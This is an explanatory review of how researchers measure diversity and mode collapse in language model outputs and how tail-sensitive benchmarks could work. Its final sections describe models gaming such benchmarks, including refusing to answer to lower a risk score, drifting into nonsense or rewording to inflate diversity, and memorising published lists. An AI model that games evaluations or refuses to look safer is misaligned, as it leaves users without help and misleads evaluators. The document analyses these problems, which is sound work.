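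Equal coverage makes the comparison fair, but it can discard the tail a researcher is looking for. In the beetle example, the second-growth sample shrinks from 140 species to 31, so the comparison leaves out most of its rare species. Comparing those would require catching more beetles in the old-growth forest. Collecting more data is much easier with language models. A researcher who wants 99% coverage can keep drawing answers until those in categories seen only once make up about 1% of the sample. Even then, the last 1% of probability could contain thousands of very rare categories.

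### Sorting answers by meaning

Counting distinct claims requires deciding when two pieces of text express the same thing. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which compared claims by 27 models, used a language model to judge whether one claim implies another, and grouped two claims together if each implied the other. "Hawking was born in Oxford" and "Oxford was Hawking's birthplace" would share a cluster, but "Hawking was born in England" would not, because it doesn't imply that he was born in Oxford.

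Each model produced roughly 8,000 claims per topic from 200 prompts. Checking every pair of claims would take too long, so the study compared each claim only with the most similar ones, then broke up clusters that had grown too large. It then cut the models' samples to equal coverage and calculated the effective number of claims.

A language model rated the clusters 4.17 out of 5 on average, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with people's. It also rated about 14% of the unclustered claims it examined as belonging in an existing cluster. Such errors matter because an unclustered claim is counted as rare. In a sample of 1,000 claims with 50 that truly occur once, coverage is about 95%. If the sorting wrongly splits off another 50, estimated coverage drops to about 90% and the effective number rises. A model that words the same fact in unusual ways could therefore appear to produce more distinct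 facts than it does.

Unlike word counts, clusters of claims can reveal a narrow range of content even when the wording varies. But they don't show whether a claim is true, so invented facts count towards diversity. They also capture little about style or the order of an argument.

### The spread of embeddings

Researchers can avoid sorting answers by using embeddings. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, the counterpart of the average similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind*. If answers with the same meaning had a distance of 0 and all others a distance of 1, this average would equal 1 − Σpᵢ², so it has the same weakness as D₂. But it needs few samples and clearly shows when a model repeats itself.

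Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure how widely the embeddings spread in every direction. They put the embeddings of n answers side by side as the columns of a matrix M and compute the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ. Its eigenvalues λⱼ are the strength of the spread along different directions, and the score is the logarithm of their product:

log det G = Σ log λⱼ.

The logarithm gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones. Suppose the strengths along two directions are 1 and 0.01. Halving the weak one lowers their sum by only 0.5%, but it lowers the log-determinant by 0.69, as much as halving the strong one would. This makes the score more sensitive to minor kinds of variation than an average distance is.

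The number of answers has to exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, which was 384 in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. Otherwise, at least one eigenvalue is zero and the logarithm has no finite value. They add a small constant to prevent this. They also derive a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If the embeddings followed a multivariate bell curve, 3,000 answers would give a 95% margin of about 1.

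But that margin covers only random error and assumes far more answers than dimensions. For bell-curve data, the size-corrected log-determinant is also about 86 too low with 1,000 answers and 26 too low with 3,000, so scores are comparable only if they are computed from the same number of answers. Gu and colleagues keep that number fixed.

One test of the score used a model trained on its own output for 50 rounds. The log-determinant fell by 151 when each round started again from the original model, and by 1,537 when each round continued from the previous model. Spread over 384 directions, the smaller drop means the typical direction kept about 67% of its strength, and the larger drop means it kept about 2%.

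Gu and colleagues also tracked a more cautious score, which allows for the worst case among unexamined answers. It fell by 142 in the milder experiment but by only 2 in the severe one, and at one point rose sharply. They interpret the disagreement between the two scores as a sign of early collapse, but it is at least as good a reason not to rely on the cautious score, which missed the larger change.

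The determinant is also limited because directions in an embedding don't correspond to topics or facts. If a rare topic's embedding is roughly a mixture of common ones, the topic can disappear with little effect on the determinant. Incoherent answers can also increase the spread, so a high score needs a separate quality check.

### Words, grammar and meaning

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) measure three kinds of diversity separately in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*. For vocabulary, they divide the number of different word sequences by the total number of sequences. They do this for sequences of one, two and three words and average the results. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so they always use 40,000 sequences.

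To measure grammatical diversity, they convert each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which, replace the words with their parts of speech, and average the distance between trees. To measure diversity of meaning, they average the distance between sentence embeddings. They applied these scores to six models with about 7 billion parameters and to human texts, with 10,000 samples for each of five tasks.

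Vocabulary scores were only weakly correlated with grammar scores (0.13) and meaning scores (−0.14), while grammar and meaning scores correlated at 0.55. Training models to follow instructions raised their vocabulary scores but lowered the other two, so someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the models had become more diverse.

A high vocabulary score isn't always a good sign either, because the score, like entropy, doesn't distinguish rare words from invented ones. One model scored highest before any training, when it was producing random tokens.

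Guo and colleagues also applied precision and recall to the grammar of stories. Precision was at least 99% for all six models, so nearly every sentence the models wrote had a structure that people use. Recall ranged from 35% for Llama to 75% for Qwen, so people used many structures that the models did not. An average grade for grammar would have reflected the high precision but not the missing structures.

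The researchers sampled at a low temperature of 0.6. Raising it increased the variety of words but had no consistent effect on the variety of meaning. They also took only one answer per prompt, so the scores measure how much a model's writing varies overall, not how much its answers to the same prompt vary.

Embedding similarity can miss differences in form. Hu, Underwood and colleagues asked eight people to judge how similar 90 pairs of texts were (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, November 2026). Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with their judgments of meaning but at only 0.140 with their judgments of form. A method that matches texts sentence by sentence correlated better with the judgments of meaning, at 0.606.

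Hu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that they resembled one another in overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, in structure and in how they opened and closed their replies. Two models with a high embedding similarity may therefore still write quite differently. Conversely, a model that uses the same template for every subject could look varied, because the embeddings mainly reflect the change of subject. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 90 pairs, but the gap between meaning and form is large.

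### A loss compared with what?

These scores can be called low only in comparison with a reference distribution, since human writing varies more in some tasks than in others. In Guo and colleagues' data, human translations had the least varied meaning of the five tasks, because the source texts covered a limited range of subjects. Low variety is appropriate in translation like this, and a model that scored higher than the human translators might be mistranslating.

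The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. Guo and colleagues found that models scored lower than people on all three measures when writing stories, but higher on vocabulary and meaning when continuing a conversation. The human conversations came from a collection written for learners of English, which keeps to everyday subjects and simple words. The models might well have scored lower than people if the comparison had used real conversations.

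Yang and Pan's reference is more convincing because it came from ELF's own training collection and, in their main experiment, the texts were the same length. If they had compared ELF's output with English in general, they couldn't have told whether rare words disappeared during generation or were already scarce in the training data. Even so, strings that aren't words made up 0.66% of one of their samples of human text and 1.14% of the other, so a difference of half a percentage point between a model and one of these samples may mean little.

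An earlier version of the model can also serve as the reference if both versions are run with the same prompts and sampling settings. That comparison shows whether training has narrowed the outputs, but not whether the earlier version's outputs were already narrower than human writing.

A missing tail is harder to detect in responses to open-ended requests for information because nobody has a full list of valid answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* uses the top 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic as its reference. The search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples, so the measured diversity of the search results is probably an underestimate. A model that scores below the search results is therefore less varied than a modest set of web pages, but a model that scores above them could still be missing much of what people have written on the topic.

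## Are released models getting narrower, and when does it do harm?

Newer models learn from a web that contains more machine-written text. If this outweighed everything else developers change, each generation of models should be narrower than the last. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) looked for this trend by counting distinct claims in the output of 27 models from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

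Each model answered 200 differently worded requests, such as "write me an essay about...", on each of 155 topics, from free speech to K-pop. It did this once unaided and once with passages from web pages added to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The models produced 1.7 million responses containing 70 million claims.

Diversity rose over time in every family except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Google's Gemma 3 and with GPT-5, whose effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o. Still, no model matched the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results were 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, the most diverse model, with an average effective number of 3,110 against 2,621. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, wrongly calls GPT-5 18.7% less varied than Google;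 the correct figure is 15.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the study's method underestimates the diversity of search.

Most models were much further behind than GPT-5. These are the study's estimates for an average model:

| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 940 |
| Model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |

Retrieval helped general topics and those tied to the United States, India, Russia, France and China more than most. Across countries, the gain correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results that supplied the passages. Wright and colleagues ran the searches from the US, which may have left out much of what people in other countries had written. They warn that the benefit could disappear if machine-written pages come to dominate the web. Simulations in *RAG Collapse* support this warning, since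 a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved were its own earlier writing.

Larger models were less diverse. Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) had an effective number about 220 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models (27 billion or more) had one about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore give more similar answers to different prompts about the same topic. Small models may also make more mistakes, which count towards diversity.

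### How strong is the evidence of a rise?

These results are hard to reconcile with a steady collapse. The effect of any machine-written text in the newer models' training data did not outweigh the effects of other changes that developers made. Such text could still be harmful, because the same models might have become even more diverse without it.

The study also can't show what happened to obscure subjects, where losses would probably appear first, because Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably well-developed English Wikipedia article. Clustering errors could exaggerate the rise if newer models word the same fact in more varied ways. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in the study, and the search baseline is a single snapshot from 1 January 2026.

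The rise also depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues compared the same responses by embedding similarity, the method behind *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the trend disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. They argue that embeddings are too coarse to detect the trend. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. GPT-5 was more varied than GPT-4o on both measures, so the evidence for that improvement is stronger than for a general trend.

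### Why repeated requests give a different picture

Kirsten and colleagues, who found that models kept writing about the same few physicists, found similar concentration in five other professions. In 6,000 responses about composers, ten models named only 121 different people, about 2% of Wikipedia's list. No model mentioned John Williams or Hans Zimmer. Coverage was highest for women philosophers, at 24%, but their list is much shorter.

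Their data include an older and a newer model from each of five developers. The table shows how many different valid people each model named when it answered 36 requests ten times each.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 38 | GPT-5.2: 41 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5: 62 | Gemini 3: 34 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1: 62 | Llama 4: 30 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 61 | Ministral 3: 68 |
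| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5: 85 | Qwen 3: 57 |

The number fell sharply for three developers and rose slightly for two. Some of the pairs differ in size as well as age, so this is weak evidence that models are getting narrower. But these results don't show the large increase that Wright and colleagues found.

Both findings can be right because the two studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues named the topic in the prompt, varied the wording and counted every claim in a long answer. Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose the person, repeated the same request and counted only the main person in each answer.

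Suppose an old model writes about ten physicists equally often and draws on 20 equally likely claims about each, while a new model writes only about Hawking but draws on 400 equally likely claims about him. The effective number of claims doubles from 200 to 400, even though the number of physicists falls from ten to one. The new model is better for someone who knows what to ask about, but worse for someone who wants to discover a physicist.

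Much of the narrowness is in models' default answers, not in what they know. When Kirsten and colleagues sent the same request ten times in separate conversations, they averaged 2.9 different valid names. When they asked once and then requested a different person nine times in the same conversation, they averaged 8.2. The ten models together named 227 people with the first method and 511 with the second.

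Another method, listing the earlier names and telling the model to avoid them, worked about as well for each model but produced only 275 names across all ten. Different models tended to move on to the same people. Some also had trouble producing valid names. Over 100 rounds, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid. It once presented a quotation from Aristotle as the words of a well-known woman philosopher.

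### Which uses suffer?

*Narrowing the Horizon* points out that similar outputs are not a problem in themselves. If a question has one right answer, a model should give that answer every time. A standard answer can also be best when several are valid. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, gives the example of a doctor who asks for possible infectious diseases and expects the most common ones first. Kirsten and colleagues add that a user's requirements can properly narrow the choice, such as a request for a book in a particular language and genre.

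Narrowing matters when someone makes many attempts at a problem and needs only one to work. For example, when a programmer runs a model's answers through a set of tests, a model that keeps trying the same approach wastes most of its attempts. Several of the experiments on checkable problems measured this loss directly, as a drop in pass@k at large k.

Narrowing can also do harm when a model writes training data. The experiment with generated mathematics problems measured this harm, but only for small models and one subject.

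A third such use is simulating a population, for example to predict the results of a survey. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% no. A model that answers yes for everyone is right about 60% of them. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of people and no for the rest is right about only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model scores higher on individual answers, but only the second predicts the 60/40 split.

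When a model informs many people, each person may get a good answer while the group learns about fewer things. *Narrowing the Horizon* adds that what people hear about most often affects which issues they consider important, so the few companies behind the main models could gain influence over public debate. Dustin Wright warns in the press release that people are "exposed to the same information over and over again". His study measured what models write, not what people read or remember, so the harm to public knowledge is still mostly a projection.

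### Models that learn from one another

One proposed protection is to have many different models instead of a few dominant ones. Hodel and West tested a small version of this idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025). They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own share. The copies then wrote continuations of real passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and trained again, for ten rounds.

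A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the real text instead of a share of it, but it then deteriorated quickly. With 16 models, perplexity on real text started high and then fell. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest perplexity. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, 16 copies did best. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped the single model most, which reduced the advantage of using several.

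Hodel and West use "diversity" in the title to mean the number of models, and they measured average perplexity. Their results therefore show that several models can predict real text better in the long run, but not that they preserve more rare facts or produce more varied answers. Splitting the data also gives each model less text to train on per round, which limits the damage once that text has become poor. They accept that this contributes to the benefit, but report further tests in which it could not explain the whole effect.

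Models can also influence one another without training, by reading each other's messages. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model talk to each other with no assigned topic, task or roles. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They also tested other models and settings, mostly for 200 rounds.

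The researchers computed an embedding for each block of ten rounds and measured its distance from the first block's embedding. The distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds, while the total number of different words kept growing. They conclude that the conversations narrowed in meaning while appearing varied.

Neither trend is strong evidence of narrowing by itself. A running total of different words cannot fall, and a conversation that keeps moving among the same few subjects would also stay at a roughly constant distance from its start. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different meanings as a share of the sample, is a better test. It fell by only 0.02 between the early and late parts of the conversations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038).

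The difference from human conversation was much larger. Kong and colleagues compared the models with Reddit discussions on the same topics and of the same length, and the human discussions scored 0.31 higher on a version of the same measure. The models' conversations seem to have been narrow from early on and to have narrowed only slightly since. Copies of a model may therefore be a poor way to simulate a human community.

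Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including changing the temperature, asking explicitly for diversity, giving the models distinct personas, mixing models from different developers and adding random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the conversations' average distance from their start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, presumably because the text was gibberish throughout. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each broke down into different nonsense.

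The experiment ran three conversations per setting, so it could have missed modest improvements. Unlike many systems in use, the models also had no new documents, tools or people to respond to. Talking to other models may not have caused the levelling off, since a single model responding to its own text levelled off in the same way. Different models' outputs also remained distinct. DeepSeek-V3 moved towards collectivist language and Phi-4 towards individualist language, and a classifier could still identify which model had written a text.

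Kong and colleagues suggest that text from such conversations may have already lost some of its range before anyone trains on it. If so, training could add to the loss, but they did not retrain any models to test this.

### From narrow answers to narrow public knowledge

Peterson's model of knowledge collapse treats knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution with long tails. In each round, 25 simulated people each choose to learn traditionally, learn from a cheaper AI system or learn nothing. Traditional learning gives a random draw from the whole distribution, while AI gives a draw only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge.

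People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true distribution. Knowledge of the tails therefore becomes more valuable when everyone neglects them, and some people should start looking for it again. But they know its value only from earlier rounds, and they adjust slowly. Every ten rounds, a new generation also assumes existing public knowledge is complete and searches only within its range.

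Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the two larger gaps as 2.3 and 3.2 times the smallest, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The size of the effect depends on strong assumptions. With a cutoff at 0.75 standard deviations, AI leaves out about 42% of the distribution. When the cutoff was two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5%, the effect was minimal. Faster learning about the value of neglected knowledge also reduced the damage. Without new generations, the tails still thinned, but the loss did not get worse over time. Peterson's simulation therefore shows how collapse could happen and what might prevent it, but not how likely it is.

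People might also stop producing new knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. When people work something out themselves, they gain both, and some of the general knowledge becomes available to everyone. AI advice about their own situation gives them much less reason to make that effort, so the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), useful general knowledge could gradually disappear.

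*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that this outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which the original paper did not measure. It also considers the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. It accepts the concern that people who stop learning for themselves leave everyone else worse off.

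*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reaches a similar result through Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the effort of finding it yourself takes away 0.2. People will then ask a model as long as it is right more than 80% of the time. But as more people ask, fewer write down anything new, and the model's accuracy falls to 80%. At that point, asking the model is worth no more than finding the answer yourself, so people are no better off than they were without it. They can do better if they check the model's answers and investigate when an answer fails.

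Evidence from actual use is mixed. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study of GPT usage data in which diversity dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, though it increased in some other periods. A feedback loop between people and models could explain the drops, but so could changes in who uses a model and what they use it for after a new release.

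## Could tail-sensitive benchmarks work without being gamed in turn?

Developers could turn several of the measurements described so far into benchmarks and report them for every model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues for this in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, saying that ways to make models more varied already exist and that developers mainly lack a motive to use them. Current benchmarks score each output in isolation, Gwern notes, so they don't penalise mode collapse. Some companies did act once they cared about the problem. Suno replaced the model behind its music generator's repetitive lyrics, and Midjourney added controls that tone down its image generator's recognisable look. A benchmark that ranked repetitive models lower might motivate other developers, but it would also give them a new score to optimise.

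### Coverage curves and worst groups

For models trained with automatic checkers, a developer could publish the whole pass@k curve (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries) next to the base model's curve. This takes a lot of compute. The Omni-MATH test described earlier, with 821 problems and 256 tries each, requires about 210,000 answers per model. The curve is also imprecise at large k, so the developer should include a second sample of the base model to show how much of any difference is chance. Outsiders can repeat the comparison only if the developer releases the base model.

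Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, so programming problems are safer to use than problems with short numerical answers. A developer could also train for the metric by rewarding a group of attempts whenever one of them succeeds. That would help users who can check the answers, so it would not be harmful gaming.

An average score can hide the loss of a rare subject. To detect it, a developer could report the score of the weakest group of questions, but that group is partly the weakest by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 20 groups of 50 questions and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The lowest observed score will then be about 69% on average. With 500 questions per group, it will be about 77%, but the benchmark will need 10,000 questions. A safeguard that needs fewer questions is to find the weakest group with half of the questions and score it on the other half.

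### The worst few percent of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, doesn't need groups. It is the average result in the worst α share of cases, where the evaluator chooses α. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which 4% of results score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% consists of all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to make up the other six percentage points, so

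CVaR = (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.30.

The mean is 0.92. A model that scores 0 in 8% of cases and 1 in the rest has the same mean, but its CVaR is only 0.20.

CVaR sometimes adds nothing to the mean. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if less than a share α of the results fall short of the maximum, then

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum) / α.

On a pass/fail benchmark, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score on the worst fraction α of cases, can be calculated from average accuracy alone. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, CVaR is 1 − (failure rate / α) when the failure rate is below α, and zero otherwise. CVaR adds information only when the grades distinguish minor failures from serious ones and enough cases fall short.

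*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models this way on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged one answer to each prompt for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and *SHARP* combined their judgments into a risk score. The CVaR of the worst 5% depends on about 45 prompts, but it statistically separated 80% of model pairs, compared with 87% for a test that used all the prompts.

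The paper reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its main table doesn't show this. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, the tail scores differ by at most 13%. Ranking by the tail instead of the average changes the order of only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so for these models and prompts the tail score adds little information to the average.

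A model can lower its risk score by refusing to answer, as Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator can counter this by grading helpfulness as well, though a vague answer may still pass both tests. Developers can also train on the tail score. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that optimises CVaR directly and lets one model operate at different levels of risk. Such training is useful if the worst cases are real failures, but it also trains the model to exploit any mistakes by the judge.

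CVaR doesn't detect a loss of variety either, because it is still calculated from the scores of individual answers. A model that writes a good article about Stephen Hawking every time does well on CVaR because none of its answers are bad.

### Estimating rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 3,000 requests will usually not appear in a test of 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities in stages with a method called RareTrap. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme responses, and generates variations of those prompts that produce responses at least as extreme. It repeats this to find increasingly rare behaviour, and each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

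One test estimated the probability that a reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be at least 20,000 tokens long. The cutoff for the longest tenth of replies rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118 in successive sets. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate. In easier cases, 200 evaluations were enough.

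The estimate applies only to one distribution of prompts. RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary requests. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Changing the second model altered some estimates by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing models under the same distribution, but not for predicting how often users will see a failure.

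*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a behaviour on any of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which is accurate enough for warning of a serious problem but not for detecting a modest change between model versions.

The staged method needs intermediate degrees of failure, such as replies that are long but not extremely long. A missing fact or a forgotten proof usually has no such steps, so RareTrap is better suited to rare bad outputs than to rare good ones that have disappeared. Developers could also train on the extreme prompts RareTrap finds, as the paper suggests. If they do, the next test should use a new random mapping, though this also changes the probability being measured.

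### Counting different answers that are also good

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety and quality together. Each model answers 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as a request for a riddle, ten times each. Generating these 11,000 answers takes far less compute than a full pass@k curve. A small language model then puts two answers in the same group if a user who had seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names go in the same group.

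The simpler of the benchmark's two scores counts the groups. The other, called utility, assumes that a user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time. If a reward model gives answer i a quality of uᵢ between 1 and 10, then

utility = 0.224 × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × uᵢ,

where the sum includes only answers that differ from all earlier ones. The factor 0.224 makes ten different, perfect answers score 10.

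| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |

Of the 20 models tested, Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers but ranked only fifteenth by utility, so grading the answers for quality removed most of its advantage. This very small model still ranked ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

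Gwern proposes many other automated tests, and some would be easy to game. In the "Telephone Game", a model repeatedly expands a story and summarises it, and its score is the number of rounds before it repeats itself. A model could raise its score without limit by drifting into nonsense. A better test uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The evaluator discards answers that are wrong by more than a factor of 100 and measures how much the rest differ. This rewards different methods only if it compares the reasoning and not just the wording.

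### Repeating the test on new versions

A developer could also keep a fixed set of prompts and compare each new model with the last. Gu and colleagues froze both the prompts and the sampling settings in their experiments on repeated training, so that any change in the scores came from the model. With 100 prompts and 100 answers to each, testing a version requires 10,000 answers. If the most common answer's share is near half, the difference in that share between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on one prompt and 0.7 points averaged over all 100. The developer can use the same answers to calculate Hill numbers, a family of diversity measures that vary in how much weight they give to rare answers.

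Outsiders may not be able to hold a model's sampling settings constant. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does not let users set the temperature.

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, a paper by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues at the 2026 ICLR conference, introduces collapsebench, software for testing in advance whether a plan to train on generated text is safe, which fixed prompts can't show. The software is still in development. It runs the whole cycle of generating text, filtering it and training the next model, so that different teams can repeat the same experiment. In a first test, which continued a model's pretraining over several rounds, accuracy fell consistently when the share of synthetic text was high. Filtering the text reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

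*ForTIFAI* (2025) measures "time to failure", the number of training rounds before a model's performance on mathematics, reasoning and knowledge tests drops below a threshold. This repeated training takes far more compute than sampling answers, and the result depends on where the researchers set the threshold. Both methods would detect narrowing better if they also tracked rare items.

### Nonsense, rewording and memorised lists

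The crudest way to inflate a diversity score is to raise the temperature. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of a game-playing base model's moves by 0.73, but increased that of its fine-tuned version by only about 0.09. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o produced 990 ideas at each of several temperatures. The ideas fell into 22 categories at 1.0 and only 23 at 1.5, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled. That garbled text could still raise a score based on wording or on the spread of embeddings.

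The usual safeguard is to count only valid answers. *Control the Temperature* (2025) draws 25 answers per prompt, measures diversity only among the correct ones and plots it against accuracy across a range of temperatures. The curve shows when a model's answers become more varied but less accurate. But a single score for the whole curve includes temperatures that no product uses, so a developer should also report the result at the default temperature.

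A low standard of validity still lets poor answers through. Under NoveltyBench's formula, ten copies of a perfect answer have a utility of 2.24, while ten different answers, each with a quality of only 2.3, have a utility of 2.3. Requiring a minimum quality would prevent this, provided that the grader doesn't mistake unusual answers for poor ones.

A model can also vary its wording while repeating the same idea. Grouping answers by meaning reduces this problem, but NoveltyBench's classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of its test pairs. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in five, independently each time, ten versions of the same answer would count as about two different ones, close to Claude 3 Opus's average. The error rate is probably lower for near-identical answers, which are easier to recognise, but a model trained against the classifier could learn which rewordings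 get counted as different answers.

*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) comes close to testing this. It trained models on NoveltyBench's prompts from real users, using a different score for value and originality from the benchmark's own, and tested them on the benchmark's handwritten prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave substantially more different answers without a significant change in quality. It is encouraging that the gain carried over to new prompts, but the benchmark's own classifier and reward model scored the answers. A second classifier or a sample of human judgments would show whether readers also notice the difference.

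Evaluators should test the diversity measures as well. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) checks how often a measure agrees with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences is more varied. Both sets have similar quality, so a measure can't do well by counting errors as variety. But the test leaves out pairs that GPT-4o rated almost equally, which are the pairs that matter when comparing two good models.

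Models can memorise published lists. A developer could train a model to recite Wikipedia's list of physicists without improving its range in any other field. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the categories secret and replacing some of them with each release. They can also run the new items on the previous model to keep scores comparable over time. Some training for the test will still occur as published results accumulate, but users would benefit if developers responded by teaching models thousands of different lists.

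Reporting several measures makes it harder to raise one at the expense of another. But by the linearity argument, adding measures that grade answers individually won't protect variety, so at least one measure has to compare whole sets of answers. Developers can still choose which results to publish, and any kind of variety that no measure covers remains unprotected.

### Errors in the answer key

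Rare facts are harder to label correctly because fewer people know them and fewer sources mention them. Labeling errors matter much more in a tail score than in an average. Suppose a model gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong and the answer key is wrong on another 20. The model's measured accuracy falls only from 97% to 95%, but 40% of its apparent failures are mistakes in the key. If a better model gets only 15 questions wrong, the same 20 mistakes in the key make up more than half of its apparent failures.

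Checking the 50 apparent failures by hand takes little work, but it finds only correct answers that were scored as wrong against the answer key. Evaluators also need to check a random sample of the passes to find wrong answers that were scored as correct. Judgments are harder to correct when the question has no definite answer. The judges in *SHARP* disagreed most about factual reliability, and two of the three were also among the models tested. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own style.

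### Whose distribution should a model match?

Better labels don't settle how varied a model's outputs should be. When someone asks a model to roll a 20-sided die, every number should be equally likely, but the right distribution is less clear when someone asks for the best car to buy. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o several times and kept getting the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people named eight different cars. Those eight people were Zhang and colleagues themselves, all from one institution, so they are hardly representative. One person would probably give the same answer each time, so whether the model should resemble an individual or a population depends on what the model is for.

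When a model is repeatedly asked to name a famous physicist, an evaluator could require each valid name to appear equally often, in proportion to the physicist's fame, or as often as the base model produces it. These standards would rank models differently, and statistics can't determine which is right. Gwern argues that similarity to ordinary web text is a poor standard for chatbots, since they are meant to behave differently from base models. Kirsten and colleagues let the minimum acceptable coverage depend on the context and the user's expectations. They also warn that reference lists such as Wikipedia's have their own gaps and biases.

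The choice of prompts involves similar judgments. In *SHARP*, differences between prompts explained 25.8% of the variation in risk scores, while differences between models explained 13.9%. Most of the prompts were in English and reflected Western concerns, so a different set of prompts might well change the results.

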